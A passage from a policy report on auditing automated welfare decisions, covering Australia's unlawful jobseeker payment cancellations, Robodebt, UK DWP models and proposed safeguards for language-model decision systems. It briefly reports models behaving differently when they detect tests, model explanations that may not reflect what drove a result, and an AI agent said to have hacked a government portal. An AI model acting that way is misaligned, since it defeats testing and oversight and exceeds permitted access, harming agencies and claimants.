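| Consultants | Whatever the client provides | Advise the client |

EU data regulators have the strongest power to stop a system, but only where it misuses personal data. Audit offices can examine a wider range of problems, but often do so only after the harm is done, as Britain's did with child benefit. A consultant's approval depends largely on what the consultant is asked. Deloitte approved Amsterdam's plan before the pilot showed its weaknesses, but its review for the Australian government severely criticised the system that penalises jobseekers.

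Four powers would let an auditor do better. The first is direct access to data and staff. Australia's Ombudsman misjudged Robodebt in 2017 partly because the department chose which documents to send. Staff also know things that no document contains, such as which warnings they have learned to ignore.

An auditor also needs to choose real decisions at random and redo them from the evidence. If 5% of an agency's decisions contain the same fault, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample that small takes little work to check, but the auditor has to know enough law to recognise the fault. Prepared test cases can't replace real files, because the agency can tune its software to pass them and some newer AI models behave differently when they detect a test.

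Auditors should be able to publish without the agency's consent, so that the agency cannot release only the most favorable of several reviews. They can still leave personal details and fraud indicators out of the public version. Someone also has to be able to halt a harmful system while the dispute about it continues.

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the Australian government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with power to monitor and audit automated decisions (Recommendation 17.2). More than three years later, the government has not set up such a body and is still developing the broader legal framework that the commission also recommended.

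Even if the government adopted Recommendation 17.2 in full, the new body might not stop another Robodebt. The recommendation covers technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use, but does not mention whether decisions are lawful. It also gives the body no power to halt a system.

### Australia's automated penalties for jobseekers

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework shows what can happen when only the agency running a system can, in practice, stop it. Since 2018, the government has used the framework to penalise people on unemployment benefits who miss compulsory appointments, job applications and other tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, Services Australia decides on the financial penalties, and private companies set most of the tasks.

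A jobseeker can get a demerit each time she fails to meet a requirement without a valid reason. After five demerits and two checks on whether she is able to meet her requirements, she can enter the "penalty zone". There, one more failure costs her one week's payment, a second costs her two weeks' payment, and a third cancels the benefit. She then has to wait four weeks and apply again.

Before April 2022, an official who found that a recipient had no reasonable excuse had to cancel the benefit. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether cancelling it was appropriate. The bill's official explanation gives one example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

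The software stayed the same. When an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, the computer immediately cancelled the payment without the official considering the new question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful. The 985 cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024 affected 964 people. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46% of those people were First Nations Australians, who made up about 16% of people using the employment service.

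The agencies had several chances to notice that the software would conflict with the amended law. In April 2021 Services Australia asked what removing "must" from the law would mean and called it "critically important" to discuss the bill. DEWR replied that it did not intend to change any processes, and Services Australia could not show investigators how it had resolved the question. DEWR's policy staff assumed that the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new discretion. Later tests checked the software against the department's business rules, but nobody had updated those rules, so the software could pass the tests while breaking the law.

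### Who stopped the cancellations

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR about something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice. It received draft advice in March 2024 but kept cancelling payments. DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, paused these cancellations on 4 July. Another 45 people then lost their payments through automated decisions under a separate power. The secretary paused those decisions on 24 September.

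If cancellations came at a steady rate, DEWR made about 350 between the lawyers' warning and the July pause. Each cost the person at least four weeks' income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought DEWR should have acted well before July, and wrote that the department had apparently passed the risk on to jobseekers rather than bear it.

No watchdog forced DEWR to pause the cancellations. DEWR staff first briefed the Ombudsman in November 2024, 14 months after the lawyers' warning. The Ombudsman reported in August 2025 and could only recommend that DEWR not resume the cancellations until it had fixed the system.

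Deloitte finished its review in June 2025. It could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound, and found that the software's logic did not match the law or the policy. Deloitte later corrected false references in its report, which it had prepared partly with generative AI, and refunded part of its fee. Auditors' work evidently needs checking too, although the department said the findings still stood and the Ombudsman had independently reached similar conclusions.

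An outside body with the power to halt penalties could have acted on the draft advice in March 2024 if DEWR had been required to share it. The main objection is that an overcautious auditor could stop a sound system and let people ignore their obligations. That risk is manageable if the power covers penalties and debts but not payments, each pause lapses after a few months unless the auditor justifies extending it, and the agency can appeal to a court. A mistaken pause would cost the government some money that it may be able to recover, whereas a jobseeker who loses her flat because of an unlawful cancellation may not get it back.

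### The October 2026 restart

DEWR has begun restoring the penalties. In June 2026, Garbutt-Young reported in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* that the computer system would be down for several months for a major upgrade. On 26 October, the department restored its powers to cancel the payments of people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks and to suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work. DEWR says it expects to resume the remaining penalties, including those for repeated failures, in early 2027.

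Duggan (2026), DEWR's secretary, argues in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the department has a responsibility to run the system as Parliament enacted it. He made the October restart conditional on successful testing, better guidance for officials and extra safeguards. The department will not apply the penalties for repeated failures until it has put people back into key parts of the process. The government has announced A$44 million for repairs, mostly for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026).

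Critics on DEWR's own advisory group were not convinced. In the joint statement *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and four other organisations argued that the department had not shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions. They also pointed out that people routinely wait more than three hours on the phone to dispute a penalty. The digital protections that a 2022 law required were still in draft.

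The critics' figures suggest that the restart matters more than the 964 known victims would imply. They say the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under the rules that were returning. One signatory, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted concerns about these other cancellations but did not investigate whether they were lawful, so the estimate remains disputed and is not an official finding. Suspensions had mostly continued during the pause, with one million in a year according to ACOSS (2025), the national council of welfare organisations.

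The signatories oppose all compulsory activities for people on benefits, so no test result would have persuaded them to support the restart, but their complaint about missing evidence is still a good one. DEWR promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) that reductions and cancellations would stay paused until it could clearly demonstrate that the process complied with the law. But the department's secretary decides whether it has done so. DEWR could make its assurance much more convincing by letting the Ombudsman choose a random sample of the new cancellations and publish what the files show.

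### An accurate system with an unlawful rule

DEWR's software had bugs. One, which IT staff found in April 2020, kept an estimated 1,165 jobseekers in the penalty zone too long, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. But the computer made the 985 unlawful cancellations just as the agencies had intended since 2018. Robodebt's program also mostly divided incomes correctly. An auditor who checks only whether a program follows its specification could miss the unlawful rules in both systems. A fairness test might miss them too, since an unlawful rule can burden every group equally.

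An auditor therefore has to begin with the statute. Before looking at the software, she could write down some test cases and what the law requires in each. For the jobseeker who turned up in the afternoon, the law requires that an official be able to leave the payment unchanged. The framework's software had no step for that, so it would have failed the test on the day the law changed. For Robodebt, one case could be a person who earned all her money before she claimed benefits. She should owe nothing, but averaging would have given her a debt.

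Testing a system against the law works only when the law itself protects people. Before October 2019, an auditor could have tested the Dutch all-or-nothing rule against the statute and found that the tax authority was applying it as the highest court required. The auditor could still have counted the families who had to repay a whole year's allowance because of a small shortfall, and sent that number to parliament, which could change the law.

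## What changes when government AI becomes more capable?

A large language model can read a payslip, compare it with a claimant's letter and draft a decision, so it could avoid some of the errors described so far. It could also make others that are harder to find, because nobody can write out its rules the way an auditor can write out Robodebt's central rule on one line.

### What benefit agencies use AI for now

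Services Australia does not use AI to process claims, according to its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, last changed in May 2026. People make the final decisions where AI assists with compliance or auditing, and digital assistants answer some of the public's questions. "AI" here excludes ordinary automation. Computers process some basic claims with predictable results, according to the agency's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* (2025). Its *Automation and AI Strategy 2025-27* (2025) lists over 600 automated processes, and about 95% of them follow fixed rules, according to iTnews' *Services Australia refines public data to guide external AI use*. A claimant could therefore receive a decision that no person made, even though the agency truthfully says it does not use AI to process claims.

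The agency has also tried machine learning on fraud and debt. Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots* describes two pilots that its officials told a Senate hearing about in early 2025. One model flagged disaster-relief claims that might involve fraud, such as identity theft, and staff checked them before paying. The other sorted a backlog of potential debts and predicted which ones, around 7% of the total, would turn out not to be debts. Managers gave those cases to junior staff because they were easy to close.

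The agency called both models "non-decision making". Asher Wolf, a digital rights advocate, objected in Information Age's *Centrelink trials AI to detect fraud, prioritise debts* that a prediction always involves deciding whom to pursue. Wolf has a point about the fraud model, since many Dutch parents came under suspicion through such selection. The agency refused to say what data it had used to train the fraud model.

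Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses AI more widely, though mostly to sort material for staff. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a tool that flags Universal Credit claimants' messages that may indicate a risk of harm, so staff can answer them sooner. The tool covers about two million messages a month, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). Two other tools scan about 25,000 documents a day to label the post and list people who may be vulnerable. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* states that their output does not affect any award. Robodebt staff overlooked vulnerable people, so these uses are promising if the department measures how many urgent messages the tools miss.

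The DWP also uses a machine-learning model to find risky applications for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that the model has saved £4.4 million since 2022 and is three times as effective as manual sampling at finding high-risk claims. But the department's own analysis found that the model disproportionately referred older claimants and people who are not UK nationals. In Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the charity Public Law Project complains that the department "has rarely been proactive" in publishing information about such models.

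The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted one deployed machine-learning model and four more in development and testing. In November 2026 the DWP was testing a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, and said staff would make all the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). The department's most senior official has told MPs that chatbot-style assistants could eventually become part of frontline support, according to Briefly's *DWP proposes AI chatbots to replace welfare advisors*.

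AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, are further off. Australia's Department of Social Services is evaluating them for internal work such as analysing information, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*. Jonathon Thorpe, deputy chief executive of Services Australia, said in September 2026 that agents could help staff but should work behind them, not in front of them. In Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026), Thorpe also asks who would be responsible for an agent and how anyone could check work done at machine speed.

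Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs is closer to using a general-purpose system on claims. It planned a trial of a "Claims Document Reader" to assist staff, and says trained officials will continue to make the decisions. But the department can change such assurances by editing its website. According to a machine-written summary in APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*, a February 2026 rewrite of the department's AI statement dropped an earlier promise that staff check all information from another of its AI tools.

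No published trial seems to have compared a general-purpose model's decisions on real benefit cases with officials' independent decisions on the same cases. The British advances model and the Australian debt pilot each made one narrow prediction. The case for more capable systems therefore rests mainly on the mistakes agencies make now.

### What a more capable system could fix

The DWP spent £311.2 billion on benefits and pensions in 2025–26. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives these estimates of what went wrong:

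| Cause | Paid too much | Paid too little |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' errors | £1.1 billion | £1.2 billion |
| Claimants' errors | £2.0 billion | £3.7 billion |
| Suspected fraud | £6.8 billion | – |

Apart from fraud, mistakes underpaid claimants by £4.9 billion and overpaid them by £3.1 billion. A system that explained the rules clearly and reminded people what to report could therefore benefit claimants more than the Treasury. Agencies tend to start with fraud detection, which is understandable given the £6.8 billion in fraud, but it means that claimants' first experience of AI may be of being suspected of fraud.

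Fixing some of these errors doesn't require advanced AI. The DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million because it failed to count income from other benefits, although its own records show which benefits it pays. The auditor thinks using this data better could significantly reduce such overpayments.

A capable system would help most where the evidence is not in any database. For the casual worker who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then claimed benefits, a system could write to her employer, read the payslips, assign her pay to the right fortnights, see that she earned nothing while claiming, and close the case before she received a letter. If this cut an official's work from two hours per case to ten minutes, Australia would have needed about 90 full-time officers to review 20,000 cases a week, instead of more than 1,100. The government would then have had much less to gain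 from making claimants find the evidence.

Such a system could also compare an agency's method with the statute. The department's lawyers did this correctly in 2014, but officials went ahead anyway. A machine's legal warning would be just as easy to ignore unless the agency had to show it to an outside body, such as the Ombudsman.

Engin and colleagues argue that a government also fails the public when it declines to use a capable system that would materially improve people's lives. That seems right, since banning a tool that would have detected underpayments does not protect a person who has been underpaid for years. It also means that agencies have a duty to find out whether their systems would materially improve people's lives.

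### Automating discretion

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal laws, has guidance for departments that want a computer to make decisions. Its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) separates decisions based on objective criteria, such as how much someone earned in a fortnight, from those that need judgement, such as whether someone made "reasonable efforts" to find work. A department should get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before it asks for a law to automate a decision that needs judgement. The law must also name a person, usually a minister or senior official, who is ultimately responsible for the computer's decisions.

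Parliamentary committees check whether such a law would "fetter" discretion, meaning that the system would apply set criteria inflexibly to cases that deserve individual consideration. In Australia, for example, software kept cancelling jobseekers' payments as if cancellation were mandatory, even after Parliament had changed "must" to "may". The legal scholar Joshua Feinzig asks whether American agencies may do something similar on purpose, by replacing case-by-case judgements with categorical rules. He calls the question longstanding but undertheorized in his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Feinzig on Closing Adjudicative Discretion* (2026).

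In its older, more detailed guidance, *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), OPC told departments that automation generally becomes riskier the more a decision depends on human cognition. It suggested that an agency might need written procedures for when an official "would always be satisfied" about a matter. Such procedures make it possible to program a judgement, but they can also create the inflexibility that the committees look for. The newer version omits the suggestion and refers departments to the Attorney-General's Department for current requirements on transparency and safeguards.

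A language model partly escapes the dilemma. It can take into account that a jobseeker who missed a morning appointment turned up in the afternoon, without needing a fixed rule for such cases. But if one model handles every such case, its tendencies become a national policy that nobody wrote or published. Officials have tendencies too, but theirs vary, so a claimant treated harshly by one official can point to the leniency of another.

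Legal scholars disagree about how much discretion a computer should have. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, finds that EU, US and Spanish rules do not prohibit AI in discretionary decisions, and thinks it suitable where the discretion involves correlations. Eric Alston and William Lehr are more sceptical. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), they argue that computation cannot replace judgement in cases the law did not anticipate, cases where settled facts still leave the legal answer open, and cases that involve weighing things with no common measure. Benefits officials face all three. For example, a new kind of gig work may fit no category in the statute, and a hardship decision may involve weighing a family's need to pay rent against the use of public money.

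Predictions about what AI can't do have often proved wrong, so it would be risky to base the case for human officials on such predictions. Engin and colleagues argue that somebody must be answerable for any decision that exercises governing authority, and that software cannot be. This argument is stronger because it does not depend on how good the system's output is.

Naming a responsible person only partly achieves this. Services Australia processed 468.5 million claims in 2023–24, including health claims. If the law treated its chief executive as having decided 1% of them, the chief executive would be answerable for about 4.7 million decisions they had not seen. Anca-Monica Ardeleanu, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority* (2026), finds it increasingly hard to maintain that officials still make the final decisions. The named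 person's responsibility is a formality unless they can stop the system and know how often it is wrong.

### Do the older safeguards still work?

Giving reasons for decisions is the safeguard that changes most as government AI becomes more capable. "We divided your yearly income by 26" is an exact account of what Robodebt's program did. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the stated reason may not be what drove the result. For example, a model might refuse a carer's claim in a sensible-looking letter that cites a missing payslip, even though it would have approved the same file under a different surname.

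If the payslips and the statute support the amount of a debt, a person can redo the sum, and the debt is correct whatever happened inside the model. The model's hidden reasons matter much more in discretionary decisions and in choosing whom to investigate, where they may be the whole problem. A tester can change the surname and see whether the result changes, much as Stewart proposes for claimants. Northon Salomão De Oliveira asks whether courts' duty to give reasons limits how far AI can enter their work (Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026)). The question is as pressing for agencies, which make far more decisions than courts do.

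Human review depends on the reviewer recognising mistakes, which is hard if she has ten minutes to check a decision based on 300 pages. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of a system's errors and spoil 3% of its correct results. If the system is wrong half the time, they reduce the error rate from 50% to 36.5%. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the same reviewers increase the error rate to 4.3%. That doesn't justify removing them, because a wrongly cancelled debt usually does less harm than a wrongly imposed one. An agency could let a single reviewer cancel a proposed debt, but require a second person to agree before anyone imposes a debt that the system had rejected.

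British law may require officials to check the AI systems they rely on. Under the 1976 *Tameside* judgment, a public authority must take reasonable steps to get the information it needs for a decision. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that an authority relying substantially on an AI recommendation should therefore examine the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. This would help people whose cases fall outside Britain's statutory safeguards because an official was meaningfully involved. But courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, so the duty would probably cover only serious neglect.

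A caseworker can't investigate a model on her own. DWP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* requires staff who use AI tools to check the accuracy of the results. That is reasonable for a summary, which she can compare with the original document. To judge a risk score, she would need the agency to tell her how often the model is wrong about similar claimants.

An AI-written summary can determine the outcome of a case if it omits a crucial payslip. OPC counts preparing a summary as automated decision-making, but says that express legal authority is necessary only when the system itself makes a decision under legislation. That distinction protects claimants less as officials rely more on the system to read the evidence for them.

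Appeals work partly because the second person is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. Suppose an agency's model is wrong in 5% of cases and everyone appeals. If an independent reviewer misses 20% of the errors, 1% of decisions are still wrong. If the reviewer relies on a model with the same blind spots and misses 90% of the errors, 4.5% of decisions are still wrong. Australia's review tribunal disclosed in June 2026 that its staff were trialling Microsoft Copilot, according to APS AI Tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal*, and the veterans' department also uses Copilot. A staff trial does not mean that tribunal members use it to decide cases. But a tribunal should know which models an agency used before it uses one itself. OPC's 2025 advice to consider excluding reviews from automation also looks wise.

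One advantage of shared errors is that they are easier to correct. If a model misreads a common type of payslip, an agency can find every file that contains one and reassess those cases. It could not do that with the scattered mistakes of 500 officials. But someone has to notice the error first, and by then the model may have repeated it in every office in the country.

Impact assessments and audits describe the system that the assessors saw, but a supplier's update can replace it overnight. An update that lowers the overall error rate can still harm particular people. Suppose a system has a 3% error rate, and an update corrects the result in 2% of cases but introduces errors in another 1%. The error rate falls to 2%, but an agency making 20,000 decisions a week now makes 200 mistakes each week that it would not have made before. Those mistakes may all affect one group, such as people paid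 in cash, even though nobody at the agency chose to treat that group differently.

### What an approval test can show

A language model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so a test that runs each case file once can miss many errors. If a model handles one kind of file correctly nine times in ten, it will probably pass a single run, but one in ten claimants with those facts would get a wrong decision.

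An agency should test the same file several times, changing the order of the documents or using a poorer photograph of the same payslip, and count the test as passed only if every result is correct. Otherwise, two people with identical facts could get different decisions because one has a better phone camera.

Small error rates also add up over a case. If a model reads each payslip correctly 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it will misread at least one of 13 payslips in about 6% of cases. At 97% accuracy per payslip, that rises to about a third. Officials misread payslips too, so an agency should give them the same files and compare error rates.

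Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Robodebt's program would have divided annual income by 26 whether or not it was being tested, but an agency can't assume that such a model would behave the same way outside the test. Under the evidence test for trust, passing an approval test means less if an unsound system would also have passed. An approval test can therefore justify starting to use a system, but the evidence for continuing has to come from its ordinary decisions.

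### New safeguards

An agency should log the documents, the instructions to the model, the model's exact version and settings, and the result, so that someone can run a decision again. Because a model can answer the same file differently each time, the person checking may need to run it many times. If only 14 of 20 runs produce a debt, the claimant has good grounds for an appeal. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this purpose. Deanna Amato, for example, learned of her debt 11 months after an officer raised it. The agency should keep the log for as long as it can recover the debt, even though storing personal records for years creates privacy risks.

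Officials should also decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer. If they redo 300 cases and find no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its decisions are wrong. At two hours a case, this takes one officer about 17 weeks. If debts are only 5% of decisions, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them, so the agency should sample debts separately. Such checks are practical, since the DWP already estimates fraud and error from statistical samples, which covered benefits making up 91% of its spending in 2025–26. Michigan's review of old fraud findings, done only after the harm, shows how much such checks can uncover.

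An agency could then let the system do more only as its measured errors allow. The thresholds here are illustrative.

| What the system does | Condition for going further |
|---|---|
| Decides old cases, with no effect on anyone | It agrees with careful human decisions at least as often as a second official does |
| Reads documents and drafts summaries for staff | Fewer than 1% of sampled summaries contain a serious error or omission |
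| Approves claims and closes enquiries | Blind re-decision finds fewer than 1% of these wrong |
| Proposes debts, which an official decides | Officials and tribunals rarely cancel them, and blind checks confirm that they are right not to |

The failures described earlier support this approach, since Robodebt and Britain's child benefit enquiries both expanded before anyone had properly tested the larger version. Amsterdam, by contrast, measured its model in a pilot and stopped. Services Australia promises to immediately pause any system that stops meeting the agency's requirements. A published error threshold would let outsiders see when it must do so. The agency would also have to go back a stage if errors rose, and the budget should not include savings from stages the system has not reached.

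Contracts with suppliers also need new terms. They should let an agency keep a fixed version of a model, get notice of any change, rerun its saved test cases before the change takes effect, and refuse an update that makes results worse for any group. They should also require the supplier to report incidents promptly. In September 2026 the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked its Medicare Statistics Portal in June and accessed non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response. The portal was a statistics site, but a benefits agency would need to hear of a similar incident within hours.

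The case for these contract terms rests mostly on reasoning about how models change, since no benefits agency seems to have tested them in a dispute. The terms also have drawbacks, because an old version may contain security flaws and a supplier will eventually stop running it. An agency can refuse an update only if it has another supplier or enough trained staff to do the work without the model, which is a good reason not to dismiss those staff as soon as the system works.

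Claimants should have their own AI help. A claimant's system could read her payslips, check the agency's calculation and draft an appeal in minutes. Under Robodebt, only about one debt in 1,460 led to a tribunal ruling on averaging. Such help could have produced many more challenges early on. Officials at Services Australia and the tax office expect people's personal agents to deal with government agents eventually. Thorpe says the agency cannot yet verify who an agent is acting for, and it is unclear who would be liable if one made a mistake.

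More appeals will strain the bodies that hear them. In *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Boughey (2026) writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Boughey also notes the worry about "cognitive surrender", in which students who rely on AI fail to develop their own skills. Similarly, a claimant who lets a model write her appeal may be unable to answer a tribunal member's questions about it. Governments will need to fund tribunals for the extra cases and let them group similar ones. Grouping cases would also help tribunals spot a faulty rule sooner.

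Welfare rights organisations, not the agency, should run the tools that help people challenge the agency. The agency can still offer an assistant that explains the rules. But if that assistant wrongly tells a student that she doesn't need to report a payment, the agency should bear the cost of the overpayment.
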